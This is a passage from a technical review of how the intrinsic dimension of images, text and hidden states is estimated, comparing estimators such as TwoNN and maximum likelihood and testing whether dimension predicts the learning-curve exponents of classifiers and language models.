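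One experiment used pictures of two dog breeds, basenjis and beagles, generated from 16, 32, 64 or 128 freely varying numbers, all at 32 by 32 pixels. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, was trained to tell the breeds apart using training sets of increasing size, and was tested on 1,700 images. Pictures generated from more numbers required more training examples to reach the same test error.

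In a second experiment, all 128 numbers stayed free and the pictures were resized to between 16 and 256 pixels on each side. This raised the ambient dimension D from 768 to 196,608 but had little or no effect on the number of examples needed. Enlarging the pictures by repeating their pixels multiplies all the distances between them by the same factor and leaves the shape of the manifold unchanged, so the test isolates the effect of D. However, the extra pixels carry no new information, unlike those in a sharper photograph.

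The control over d is less exact, because the number of free inputs is only an upper limit. Pope and colleagues estimated the dimension of the basenji pictures from 10,000 samples, using the distances to each picture's 20 nearest neighbours:

| Free numbers | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated dimension | 2.2 | 5.5 | 11.8 | 19.0 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 31.3 |

The estimated dimension hardly changes once the generator has more than 32 free numbers. The generator may barely use the additional numbers, or 10,000 pictures may be too few to reveal them. The difference matters for predicting the loss, because with an exponent of 4/d, halving it would take about 250 times as much data if d is 32 and about four billion times as much if d is 128.

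Pope and colleagues compare the order of the learning curves and do not fit exponents to them, so their experiment supports the direction of the effect but not the 1/d law. Freeing more of the generator's inputs also makes the pictures more varied, which can increase the volume of the set or the overlap between the breeds. Either could increase the amount of data needed even if the exponent stayed the same.

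They found similar orderings with two other methods. One added random noise to CIFAR-10 images within a chosen number of dimensions, from 256 to 2,560. The estimated dimension rose from 28 to 197, far below the true values, and the data requirements rose in largely the same order. As with Bahri and colleagues' noise, the problem is that the noise also makes the objects harder to recognize.

The other method applied up to four transformations (scaling, shifting, rotating and shearing) to images of letters in various fonts. The estimated dimension rose from 3.2 with no transformations to 9.4 with all four, and on the whole the classifier again needed more examples. This is a fairer test than adding noise because the letters stay legible. But a classifier also has more to learn when letters can appear in any position or orientation, and the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of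 dimension.

### Manifolds with known geometry

All these experiments measure prediction error, which depends on the target as well as the data. Koulakis and Seibold instead measured how well a method can reconstruct the manifold. They produced images by varying known factors in small steps. Their version of dSprites, a set of simple shapes, has three shapes and 16 values each for size, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position, giving 196,608 images of 64 by 64 pixels. Because the images form a regular grid, simple differences between neighbours give the manifold's volume and curvature and an estimate of its reach.

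They fitted flat patches to training samples of different sizes and recorded the largest distance from any of 500 test points to the fitted surface. This is a worst-case error, like the covering radius. They compared the exponents with two of the published rates, 1/d for little or no noise and 2/(2+d) for perpendicular noise.

| Data | d | 1/d | 2/(2+d) | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
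| dSprites, one factor | 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| dSprites, two factors | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, three factors | 3 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| dSprites, four factors | 4 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Photographed objects (COIL-20) | 3 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Sphere | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Torus | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Koulakis and Seibold conclude that the measurements are closer to 1/d than to 2/(2+d). This is true of the image sets with three or four factors, but at d = 1 the measurements are closer to 2/(2+d), and at d = 2 the two rates are equal. The measured exponent falls as they add factors to dSprites, but much less steeply than 1/d.

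Smoothness may explain some of the differences. A flat patch of width ε deviates from a smooth surface by only about ε², which suggests an exponent of 2/d. For the sphere and the torus this is 1, which is close to their measured exponents. Images of shapes with sharp edges form a much rougher manifold. When such a shape moves slightly, the number of pixels that change is proportional to how far it moves, so the straight-line distance between the two images grows only as the square root of that movement. Koulakis and Seibold soften the edges when they generate the images, but steps of more than about a pixel could still show this effect. The exponent would then be about 1/(2d), which fits the results for one and two factors but is too low for three and four.

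The experiments also included a neural network trained on the four-factor images. The network, a β-VAE, is an autoencoder that compresses each image to ten numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Its error fell with an exponent of only 0.11, half that of the flat patches, and did not follow a power law well. The network used standard settings with little tuning, so a better-trained one might do better. Still, the result shows that a network does not automatically achieve the rate that the dimension of its data allows.

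A benchmark of this kind can reach only about four or five dimensions. Ten factors with 16 values each would require about a trillion images of each shape. Finer steps also stop helping eventually, because neighbouring images then differ mainly in how the computer rounds a shape to whole pixels.

The comparison also tests only the slopes of the bounds. Koulakis and Seibold chose the constants afterwards so that the bounds just touched the measured curves, because the constants in the proofs are far too large to use. For noisy data, the constant in the proof of the upper bound includes the number of ways to choose d coordinates out of D, which is about 10^13 for the four-factor images, where D is 4,096. Another factor is a quantity raised to the power D.

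## Estimating the dimension of real images and text

Researchers have to infer the intrinsic dimension, d, of photographs or text from samples. Most estimators use the distances between neighbouring samples, because the probability mass in a small ball of radius r is proportional to r^d.

### The ratio of two distances

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, an estimator that uses only the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, r₁ and r₂.

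Suppose the density is constant near the point. Given r₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the d-dimensional ball of radius r₂. The ratio μ = r₂/r₁ exceeds a number m if the nearest neighbour lies in the inner ball of radius r₂/m, which has a fraction m^(-d) of the volume. Therefore

probability that μ ≤ m = 1 - m^(-d)

The density cancels out, so it can vary across the dataset as long as it is nearly constant within r₂ of each point. Setting the probability to 1/2 gives a median ratio of 2^(1/d).

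To estimate d, Facco and colleagues plot -log(1 - F) against log μ, where F is the fraction of points whose ratio is at most μ. The formula predicts a straight line through the origin with slope d. They leave out the largest 10% of ratios because a few isolated points can distort the slope. For 2,500 samples from a heavy-tailed distribution in 20 dimensions, the estimate was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest 10%.

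| d | Median ratio | Estimate if the median is 0.01 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.414 | 1.96 |
| 5 | 1.149 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 1.072 | 8.8 |
| 20 | 1.035 | 16 |
| 30 | 1.023 | 21 |
| 40 | 1.017 | 26 |

In high dimension the median ratios are so close together that a small distortion changes the estimate a lot. With 10,000 samples, random variation causes an error of only about 1% in d, whatever d is. But curvature, edges, noise and changes in density can shift the ratios systematically, and averaging over many points does not remove this error.

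### Why a good estimate needs good coverage

TwoNN assumes that the data look flat and uniform out to the second neighbour, which can be far away in high dimension. With 1,000 samples on a 20-dimensional sphere, the nearest neighbour is typically about 50 degrees away. At that distance, the mass of a ball of radius r grows only about as fast as r^16, rather than r^20, because the sphere is curved. *Manifold Dimension Estimation* (Bi and Lafaye de Micheaux, 2025) reports an average TwoNN estimate of 16.4 for this sphere. By the same calculation that gives r^16, raising the estimate to 19 would take tens of millions of samples.

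Estimating the intrinsic dimension d is partly circular, because a good estimate requires close neighbours, and the number of samples needed to provide them depends on d. An estimate of 16 could mean that d is 16, or that d is 20 and the samples are too sparse to show it.

Bi and Lafaye de Micheaux cite a proof that, for well-behaved manifolds, the best estimator's probability of getting the dimension wrong falls exponentially with the number of samples n. But the constants in that exponential are unknown for real data, so the proof does not establish how many photographs are enough to estimate the dimension reliably.

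### Using more neighbours

The most widely used estimator is the maximum-likelihood method that Levina and Bickel published in 2004. It uses the distances T₁, T₂, ..., T_k from a point to its k nearest neighbours. Given T_k, the closer neighbours are spread evenly through the ball of radius T_k, so the average of log(T_k/T_j) is 1/d. Inverting the observed average gives the estimate at that point:

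estimate of d = [ (1/(k-1)) · Σ log(T_k/T_j) ]^(-1), with j running from 1 to k - 1

To estimate the dimension of a whole dataset, MacKay and Ghahramani recommended averaging the quantity in brackets over all points and then inverting the average. TwoNN uses the same information as the case k = 2. A larger k reduces random error but relies on the data being flat and uniform over a larger region. Bi and Lafaye de Micheaux obtained an average estimate of only 13.2 for the 20-dimensional sphere with 1,000 samples and k = 100.

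### Using a diffusion model

*Diffusion Models Encode the Intrinsic Dimension of Data Manifolds* (Stanczuk, Batzolis and colleagues, 2024) estimates dimension from a trained diffusion model instead of from distances between samples. At low noise, the score points almost directly toward the manifold, so it lies almost entirely in the D - d directions perpendicular to the manifold.

The method starts from one data point and makes 4D slightly noisy copies of it, or 12,288 copies for a 32 by 32 colour image. The model computes the score at each copy, and the scores form the columns of a matrix. A singular value decomposition then measures how strongly the scores vary along each of D directions. About D - d of these values should be large and the other d close to zero, so the estimate of d is the number of values after the largest drop between successive values. Stanczuk and colleagues repeat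 this at several data points and take the highest estimate.

In the paper's controlled experiments, this method outperformed established estimators. It may partly avoid the circularity, since a network can in principle locate a smooth manifold more finely than the training samples cover it. But the method depends on the network learning the manifold correctly. The noise must also be small compared with the scale on which the manifold bends, or the perpendicular directions will differ from one noisy copy to the next.

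Shrinking the noise further does not solve this. Tempczyk, Garncarek and colleagues point out in *A Wiener Process Perspective on Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) that digital images and sound take discrete values, so noise much smaller than the steps between those values reveals nothing useful. Training is also too imprecise to capture very small changes in density.

A related method, LIDL, measures how the density of the noised data at a point changes with the noise level σ. Noise spreads the data over D - d perpendicular directions, so for small σ the density is proportional to σ^(d-D), and its slope on logarithmic axes is d - D, which gives d. The estimate is too high where data are sparse. For a standard normal distribution on a line, with noise of variance 0.02, the estimate three standard deviations from the centre is about 1.15 instead of 1.

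### Values for image sets

Pope and colleagues applied the maximum-likelihood method to seven standard image sets, and three other methods to four of those sets. One of these methods, GeoMLE, is meant to correct the maximum-likelihood estimate for curvature and uneven density. Another, the graph method, compares distances along chains of neighbouring images with distances on spheres of known dimension.

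| Image set | Maximum likelihood, k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 20 | GeoMLE | TwoNN | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 7 | 11 | 13 | 25 | 15 | 7 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 9 | 14 | 19 | 21 | 7 | 6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11 | 18 | 23 | 93 | 9 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 21 | 26 | 96 | 11 | 7 |
| CelebA (faces) | 9 | 17 | 26 | – | – | – |
| MS-COCO (everyday scenes) | 22 | 33 | 36 | – | – | – |
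| ImageNet | 26 | 38 | 43 | – | – | – |

All these estimates are far below the number of pixels, but they vary widely, from 7 to 96 for CIFAR-10. The order of the datasets also depends on the method, since TwoNN gives handwritten digits a higher dimension than the photographs in CIFAR-100. Pope and colleagues preferred maximum likelihood because its estimate came closest to the expected value of 10 for pictures of basenjis generated with ten free inputs. For some other generated pictures, such as those of coffee, its estimates stayed below 10 at every k they tried.

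The range of 26 to 43 for ImageNet may be partly an artefact of the calculation. On ideal data the maximum-likelihood estimate should not depend on k, but for generated pictures with two free inputs it was 1.1 at k = 3 and 2.0 at k = 10. Most of the estimates in the table also rise roughly in proportion to (k-2)/(k-1), as they would if the calculation divided by k - 2 instead of the formula's k - 1. If that is the reason, the corrected estimates for ImageNet are about 45 to 52. Even these could be too low because the samples are sparse, as may have happened with the generated pictures with 64 or 128 free inputs.

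The estimated dimension also depends on the choice of images. For pairs of ImageNet classes shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the estimates were between 15 and 22. A difference of this size greatly affects coverage, because each additional dimension doubles the data needed to halve the gaps.

### Eight estimators compared

Bi and Lafaye de Micheaux tested their eight estimators on manifolds of known dimension and on three real datasets. Five use distances between samples: TwoNN, maximum likelihood, MADA, TLE and a Wasserstein method based on the work of Block and colleagues. DanCo also uses the angles between neighbours, and compares the data with simulated samples of each possible dimension. Local PCA counts the directions in which the samples in a small neighbourhood vary appreciably, and CA-PCA adds a correction for curvature.

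The noisy sphere in the table has radius 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.09 in each of ten coordinates. The 698 face images vary in two pose angles and the direction of the light, so their dimension should be 3. The DanCo values for real data come from earlier studies.

| Estimator | 5-dimensional sphere | The same, with noise | 20-dimensional sphere | Faces | Handwritten 1s | Spoken letters |
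|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoNN | 4.9 | 7.2 | 16.4 | 3.5 | 13.0 | 9.1 |
| Maximum likelihood | 4.7 | 5.3 | 13.2 | 4.3 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| MADA | 4.6 | 5.0 | 12.6 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 13.6 |
| TLE | 4.9 | 5.4 | 12.9 | 4.7 | 7.9 | 12.6 |
| Wasserstein | 4.9 | 6.1 | 15.1 | 4.1 | 9.5 | 13.4 |
| DanCo | 5.9 | 8.2 | 19.9 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 19.0 |
| Local PCA | 6.0 | 8.2 | 20.8 | 10.1 | 15.4 | 34.4 |
| CA-PCA | 5.0 | 5.2 | 21.0 | 25.7 | 84.7 | 54.2 |

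The five distance-based methods underestimate the dimension of the 20-dimensional sphere, and the error is already visible at d = 10. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) show in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the error grows drastically for TwoNN and maximum likelihood as the true dimension increases further.

The two PCA methods seem to do much better on this sphere because their neighbourhoods were so large that they measured the dimension of the flat space containing it. For spheres of dimension d from 14 to 20, their estimates were all within about 0.2 of d + 1, the dimension of that space. With 2,000 samples and better-chosen neighbourhoods, they gave 19.7 and 20.2. They did worst of all on real data, and Bi and Lafaye de Micheaux suggest this is because many small variations add up when the ambient dimension is high.

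Changing the radius of the 5-dimensional sphere from 0.001 to 100 had almost no effect on any estimate, since it multiplies every distance by the same factor. Curvature that varied from place to place made the estimates less accurate. As the bends in a three-dimensional manifold in six dimensions became more uneven, TwoNN's estimate rose from 3.0 to 3.3, the maximum-likelihood estimate from 3.4 to 4.5, and CA-PCA's from 5.4 to 6.0, the highest value possible.

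Uneven density had a larger effect. With 2,000 samples concentrated in parts of the 20-dimensional sphere, TwoNN gave an estimate of 6.4, DanCo 6.9 and CA-PCA 11.4. Real data are rarely uniform, so this may be the most worrying result for measurements on photographs.

Noise raises dimension estimates because it adds variation in every direction, while sparse sampling lowers them, so the two errors can cancel. On one noisy 20-dimensional sphere, TwoNN's average estimate was close to the true value with 500 samples (20.8) but too high with 2,000 (22.7).

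Bi and Lafaye de Micheaux recommend TwoNN and CA-PCA as defaults, with DanCo as a third estimate when the two disagree. On all three real datasets, they disagreed by a factor of about six or seven. The true dimensions of the digits and the spoken letters are unknown. The accepted ranges, 8 to 11 for the digits and 16 to 22 for the letters, are themselves estimates, so agreement with them is weak evidence of accuracy.

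### Checking the estimate at several scales

Facco and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate on random subsets of the data. Neighboring points are farther apart in smaller subsets, so faint noise affects the estimate less. If the estimate stays constant over a range of subset sizes, it describes the data at that scale.

For a plane with slight noise in 20 other directions, the estimated dimension was 2 at around 1,000 samples and rose when more samples made the noise visible. For the face images, the estimate levelled off at 3.5 once the sample exceeded about 400 images. For samples from a set of 1,032 handwritten 2s, it was steady at 13.4 between 300 and 500 images, then rose.

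Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, developed Gride, an estimator that keeps all the data and uses more distant neighbours instead. It can compare the distances to a point's second and fourth neighbours, for example, or to its 32nd and 64th. Gride is less sensitive to noise than TwoNN and shows how the estimated dimension changes with scale.

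### Text and hidden states

Text is a sequence of symbols, and there is no obvious distance between two sentences. Researchers therefore estimate the intrinsic dimension of the vectors that a language model computes from text, so the estimate depends on the model and layer as well as the text.

Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, analyzed more than 25,000 chains of reasoning about law, science, code and mathematics from two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each final-layer hidden state has thousands of coordinates, but the maximum-likelihood estimate of the states' dimension was about 20 to 25 in every subject and for both models. Capturing 95% of the variance took many more linear directions, between 235 and 501 in the cases Anderson quotes, as expected for a strongly curved set.

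These estimates are in the range where maximum likelihood tends to underestimate dimension, so the true dimension could be considerably higher. Successive states in one chain of reasoning are also not independent samples, and a state's nearest neighbours may come from its own chain.

Schulte and Rügamer avoided that second problem by taking one state per passage. They ran 10,000 Wikipedia passages through three language models and applied Gride to the last token's state in each layer. The estimated dimension changed from layer to layer and rose in the early layers. Other researchers have found similar patterns in image classifiers and interpreted them as stages in the formation of abstractions.

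A network layer cannot raise the true dimension in this way, because it increases distances by at most a constant factor L (for the usual components and bounded inputs). If N balls of radius ε cover its input, N balls of radius Lε cover its output. The output's covering number therefore cannot grow faster than the input's as the balls shrink. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates are not even consistently biased relative to the true dimension. The same holds if the data lie on several manifolds. They also found rising estimates within single ImageNet classes.

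Their argument concerns the dimension in the limit of infinitely fine resolution. A layer can magnify directions in which the data varies little until that variation is as wide as the gaps between samples. This raises the dimension at that scale but leaves the limit unchanged. Coverage depends on the dimension at the scale of the current gaps, so a rising estimate can still be informative about coverage, though it applies only near the sample size used to measure it.

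### Several manifolds of different dimension

A single value of d also assumes that the dimension is the same everywhere. Brown, Caterini and colleagues argue in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) that images lie on several separate manifolds of different dimension. For example, handwritten 8s probably vary in more independent ways than handwritten 1s.

To test whether the manifolds are separate, Brown and colleagues used generators that transform random noise continuously into images. Such a generator cannot produce two disconnected sets from one connected range of noise, so it has to produce some images between them. They compared one generator for a whole dataset with a separate generator for each class, using the same total computation. As a control, they also trained separate generators on random groups of images. The scores below are Fréchet inception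 distances, which compare features of generated and real images, and lower scores are better.

| Image set | One generator | One per class | One per random group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19.1 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| FMNIST (clothing) | 51.2 | 36.8 | 61.1 |
| SVHN | 89.8 | 83.7 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 146.7 | 133.3 | 154.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 145.0 | 209.9 | 146.5 |

The results for MNIST, FMNIST and CIFAR-10 support the hypothesis, while those for SVHN are inconclusive. On CIFAR-100, separate generators did much worse, which Brown and colleagues attribute to the small number of images per class. Separate generators could also help if the classes were connected but easier to learn one at a time.

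They then estimated the dimension of each class by maximum likelihood. The estimates varied widely between classes in every dataset they tested except SVHN, and the variation was similar for different values of k. Classes of higher dimension were also harder to classify.

An average over such classes can be misleading. If half the data have dimension 5 and the other half have dimension 20, averaging the inverses of correct pointwise estimates gives a dimension of 8 for the whole dataset. But as the number of samples n grows, the 20-dimensional half contributes most of the average nearest-sample distance, so that average eventually falls as n^(-1/20).

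### Varying dimension within one class

In *CW Complex Hypothesis for Image Data*, Wang and Wang (2024) argue that the dimension varies even within a connected set of images. They made 50,000 small images of a rectangle and a disk, with one number controlling each shape, so the set should have two dimensions. But when one shape hides the other or moves out of the picture, only one number affects the image. About 27% of the images lay close to one-dimensional curves attached to the two-dimensional part.

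The dimension could vary from one photograph to another for similar reasons. A portrait may or may not include a beard, which can vary in many ways. A distant school bus may be only a few yellow pixels, too few to show the details visible up close. Wang and Wang therefore propose that images lie near CW complexes, which are sets made of pieces of different dimensions joined at their edges.

Their test measures how much the local maximum-likelihood estimates vary. On a manifold of constant dimension, the bracketed quantity in the formula is an average of k - 1 random terms, each with mean and standard deviation 1/d. Its variance is 1/((k-1)d²), so multiplying the variance by k - 1 and dividing by the squared mean should give 1. For the rectangles and disks, the result was 3.6 at k = 20 and 17 at k = 100. It was also well above 1 for every class they tested in six standard image sets, but close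 to 1 for points on artificial ellipsoids.

This is good evidence against a uniform manifold at the scale of the test, but weaker evidence that the dimension itself varies. Sharp changes in density, uneven noise or a small reach could also make the local estimates vary. The scale was also coarse, since with k = 100 each neighbourhood contained 2% of the images in an MNIST class and 20% of those in a CIFAR-100 class.

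### Tokens and clock arithmetic

A language model first maps each token, which is a word or part of a word, to a vector called an embedding. On a manifold with little curvature, the volume within distance r of a point should grow as a fixed power of r. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) tests this separately around each token's embedding and rejects it for some tokens in each of the four language models examined, including GPT-2. Some tokens also violate a weaker hypothesis, which allows the dimension to be higher at short distances than at longer ones, as noise around a manifold would produce.

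These results rule out a smooth, gently curved manifold around those tokens, but they do not determine the shape of the hidden states for whole passages, which combine many tokens. A vocabulary is also finite, so at fine enough resolution its embeddings are isolated points of dimension zero.

Modular addition, or clock arithmetic, is an extreme case. According to *Symmetry without a manifold*, networks can solve it exactly by arranging the numbers so symmetrically that each number's two nearest neighbours are equally far from it. Every ratio μ is then 1 and every log μ is zero, so TwoNN has no slope to fit and its estimate of the dimension is undefined.

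Adding a little noise separates the two distances and produces an estimate. But log μ is then proportional to the size of the noise and the estimate to its inverse, so the estimate can take almost any value, including a plausible one. The study confirmed this over a thirtyfold range of noise and found no interval where the estimate was constant, whereas a continuous torus treated in the same way gave a stable value near 2. For the embeddings of one trained network, TwoNN gave a dimension of 68, although each vector had only 64 coordinates.

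The same symmetry can occur when researchers record brain activity at evenly spaced values of a stimulus. The stimulus may vary along a curve, but TwoNN then measures the noise in the recordings instead of the curve's dimension.

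## Learning curves of trained classifiers and language models

If the manifold theory describes real training, the intrinsic dimension d of a dataset should predict the slope of the learning curve. For piecewise linear networks, the predicted exponent α is 4/d, so 4/α should equal d. Testing this requires measuring α from the losses of trained networks and, separately, d from the distances between samples.

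### Image classifiers

Sharma and Kaplan made this comparison on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network from a TensorFlow tutorial. They varied only its width and estimated d in the last hidden layer. The value of 4/α matched d "quite well", and the estimate of d changed by only about 10% between the smallest and largest networks.

The 4/d law for parameters assumes practically unlimited data, but even their smallest networks did better on the training images than on new ones, a weakness in the test that they acknowledge. The training loss followed a similar power law, so overfitting probably did not create the exponent. The power laws were less clear on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and SVHN, so CIFAR-10 is the main evidence.

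Other researchers had trained more powerful networks on CIFAR-10 and found an error-rate exponent of about 0.5 and a dimension of about 8. These values also fit, since 4/0.5 = 8, although they come from different networks.

This d describes the features that a network has learned for its task. Estimates of intrinsic dimension from the pixels of CIFAR-10 range from 7 to 96, depending on the method. Sharma and Kaplan expect the best architectures to reduce the same images to the fewest dimensions. If so, nobody can predict the exponent from the dataset alone, because d can be measured only after training.

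Bahri and colleagues varied the number of training images for a four-layer convolutional network and a wide residual network on several standard image sets. In their teacher-student experiments, the learning-curve exponents had closely followed 4/d, where d is the intrinsic dimension of the data, but they call the relation "less clear" on the standard sets. Poor estimates of d could explain the mismatch. The functions the networks had to learn could also explain it, since Bahl and colleagues found exponents well above 4/d for particle collisions whose dimension they knew exactly.

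### The dimension of GPT-2's hidden states

Language models have much smaller exponents. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the loss of GPT-type models falls as P^(-0.076) over at least five orders of magnitude, where P is the number of parameters. If the exponent equals 4/d, where d is the intrinsic dimension of the data, then d is about 53.

Sharma and Kaplan estimated the intrinsic dimension d of final-layer hidden states in the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They used the final layer because predicting from an earlier layer would miss information that later layers add from other tokens. The estimate was above 90 for 10,000 hidden states, each from the last token of a different text, but about 7 for 1,024 tokens from a single passage, so the hidden states do not have the same dimension at every scale.

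Sharma and Kaplan predict only that α is at least 4/d, so a measured dimension of 90 is consistent with their theory, although α = 4/d would require d to be 53. The calculation behind 4/d gives an upper bound on the loss, and a target with a simple structure can be much easier to learn, as their sums of small teachers were. The estimate of d may also be too high, because a transformer may never gather all the data onto one manifold in a single layer, or may superimpose several manifolds in the same layer.

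The inequality makes the theory hard to refute. Any estimate of d above 53 is consistent with it. Estimates below 53 should count against it, and some exist, such as Anderson's values of 20 to 25 for Llama models. But most estimators underestimate high dimensions, so a defender can reply that the true dimension is larger. Settling the matter would require an estimator that is accurate at d = 50 and far more than 10,000 samples.

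The length of the power law does give Sharma and Kaplan some support. In high dimension, even a small improvement in resolution requires a much larger model, so the law should hold over many orders of magnitude in model size. If d were 53, a model with 100,000 times as many parameters would divide the manifold into cells only 1.24 times narrower. Its loss would still fall by 58%, because the loss is proportional to the fourth power of the cell width.

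### Predicting the exponent for text

Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, report a much closer match, with a much smaller d. They begin with a theorem about regression. The inputs lie on a compact d-dimensional manifold with positive reach, and the target has smoothness s of at most 1. Among transformers of a suitable size, the one with the lowest training loss then has

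squared error of order at most D d² · n^(-2s/(2s+d))

apart from logarithms and constants that depend on the manifold. For a Lipschitz target, s = 1 and the exponent is 2/(2+d).

The proof covers the manifold with patches and constructs a transformer that converts each input to local coordinates on its patch, approximates the target there and adds up the results. The number of layers grows only with log d, whatever the accuracy, but the network has to be extremely wide, with on the order of d · n^(d/(2s+d)) attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. For a billion samples with d = 15 and s = 1, that is about a billion heads in a layer, ignoring constants. The theorem therefore does not describe the networks in the experiments, though the exponent could still apply to them.

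For those experiments, Havrilla and Liao trained models of 125 million parameters on three collections of text, varying the amount of text over three orders of magnitude. The collections were web pages (OpenWebText), SQL database code, and simple stories written by other language models (TinyStories). To estimate the intrinsic dimension d, they passed 1,024 tokens of each test document through a trained model and kept 32 of the final-layer states, chosen at random. They pooled these states across documents and applied the maximum-likelihood method, with 20 neighbours, to batches of 4,096 states.

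The observed data exponents were between 0.10 and 0.15, and the predictions were within 0.02 of them, usually slightly too high. The predicted order of the datasets was also correct, with the fastest improvement on TinyStories and the slowest on OpenWebText.

This is the best direct agreement between d and an exponent for text, but it rests on three datasets whose exponents differ by at most 0.05. The estimate of d also depends on how one measures it. For The Pile, a large mixed collection of text, it rose from 15.6 to 20.0 when a larger model computed the states. In another comparison, it fell from 15.9 to 12.9 as the sequences became longer. The predicted exponent is 0.134 for d = 12.9 and 0.091 for d = 20.0, so these choices can matter almost as much as the choice of dataset. The prediction also assumes s = 1. At d = 15, the standard rate for s = 2 would give 0.21 instead of 0.12.

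The discrepancy with Sharma and Kaplan is larger, as they found more than 90 dimensions in a model of almost the same size. They took one token from each text, whereas Havrilla and Liao took 32. If many of a state's nearest neighbours came from its own document, Havrilla and Liao's estimate would fall towards the low value for a single passage. The maximum-likelihood method also tends to underestimate dimensions in this range. With d = 90, the formula 2/(2+d) would predict an exponent of 0.022.

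For model size, the predicted exponent is 2/d. The estimate of 15.6 for OpenWebText gives 0.13, well above the published 0.076 for GPT-type models.

Havrilla and Liao also eliminate d by combining the two formulas. If α_P is the exponent for model size, the exponent for data should be α_P/(1 + α_P). For DeepMind's Chinchilla models, described in 2022, α_P is 0.34, so the predicted data exponent is 0.25, and the published value is 0.28. For the GPT-type models, the predicted value is 0.070 and the published value is 0.095. The formula always makes the data exponent smaller than the model-size exponent, but Sharma and Kaplan note that it is slightly larger in most published measurements.

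### Dimensions calculated from exponents

Some researchers reverse the calculation and estimate d from measured exponents. Miñoza, Legara and Monterola (2026), in *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning*, derive α ≥ 2/d for Lipschitz targets, then calculate 2/α from published exponents. Their estimates run from about 5.3 for mathematics to 26.3 for large language models. The last figure is 2/0.076. Sharma and Kaplan converted the same exponent to 53, twice as large, because they assume a smoother target. *DIVER-1* (2025), a study of models trained on recordings from electrodes inside the skull, suggests that the data exponent could reveal the intrinsic dimension of brain signals.

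A dimension calculated from the exponent cannot test the theory, because the two agree by construction. Sharma and Kaplan point out that their theory would be "tautological" for real data without a separate measurement of d. The conversion also returns a number for data with no manifold, such as the clock arithmetic in *Symmetry without a manifold*. For one of Bahl and colleagues' particle collisions, 4/α was 2.1, although the collision had five degrees of freedom. If the inequality holds, the result is a lower limit on d, and it may be far below d.

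### The irreducible loss

The exponents themselves depend on how people fit the curve. Nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty, so the loss of a language model approaches a positive floor, the irreducible loss E:

loss = E + B · n^(-α)

On logarithmic axes this is a curve whose slope at any point is -α · (loss - E)/loss. A straight line fitted to it therefore gives an exponent of roughly α times the share of the loss above the floor E. If E is 1.8, the current loss is 2.5 and α is 0.37, only 28% of the loss is above the floor, so the apparent exponent is about 0.10.

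Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that leaving E out of the fit can understate exponents by more than a factor of two. For six models from Pythia, an open family of language models, including E nearly doubled the model-size exponent and reduced the squared error almost tenfold. They also refitted the Chinchilla results separately for each model size and got data exponents mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.41. Their own two-layer transformers, trained on web text with a context of 100 tokens, gave a mean of 0.51.

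The table lists the dimensions calculated from these exponents using the formulas on the previous pages. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent describes the whole loss, while the others describe only the loss above the floor.

| Data exponent | α | Data needed to halve that loss | d from 4/α | d from 2/α | d from 2/α - 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.095 | about 1,500 times | 42 | 21 | 19 |
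| Chinchilla, refitted by Barkeshli and colleagues | 0.41 | 5.4 times | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Two-layer transformers of Barkeshli and colleagues | 0.51 | 3.9 times | 8 | 4 | 2 |

Inverting Havrilla and Liao's formula, as in the last column, would give English text a dimension of about 2. That is not credible, because the states from a single passage already have an estimated dimension of 7. An exponent of 0.51 satisfies the inequality α ≥ 4/d, but if d is 90, the lower limit is 0.044, and the dimension explains very little of the actual slope.

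The floor also affects the agreement that Havrilla and Liao found. They fitted straight lines to the total loss, but the error in their theorem goes to zero, so it corresponds only to the loss above the floor. If including a floor doubled their exponents to between 0.2 and 0.3, their formula would give a dimension of about 5 to 8, but their estimates for text were mostly between 13 and 20.

Barkeshli and colleagues warn that their exponents depend on the range of data included in the fit, even for Chinchilla. Therefore, neither an exponent near 0.5 nor one of 0.095 is a settled value for language.

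### Power laws without a manifold

Barkeshli and colleagues also trained transformers on data that seem to have no manifold. They made a random graph of 8,192 nodes and 53,292 edges and generated sequences by repeatedly moving from the current node to a randomly chosen neighbour. Each node was a token, and a two-layer transformer learned to predict the next token.

The loss above the floor fell as a power of the amount of data, with a mean exponent of 0.75, and as a power of model size, with a mean exponent of 1.03. For data, the power-law fit had about 1/24 the squared error of the best exponential curve.

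A graph like this has no finite dimension in the usual sense. On a d-dimensional manifold, the volume within distance r of a point grows as r^d. In the random graph, each node has about 13 neighbours, so about 170 nodes are two steps away and about 2,000 are three steps away, and this growth is exponential until the walk runs out of new nodes. The graph also has no power law in its node frequencies or step probabilities, which rules out another common explanation.

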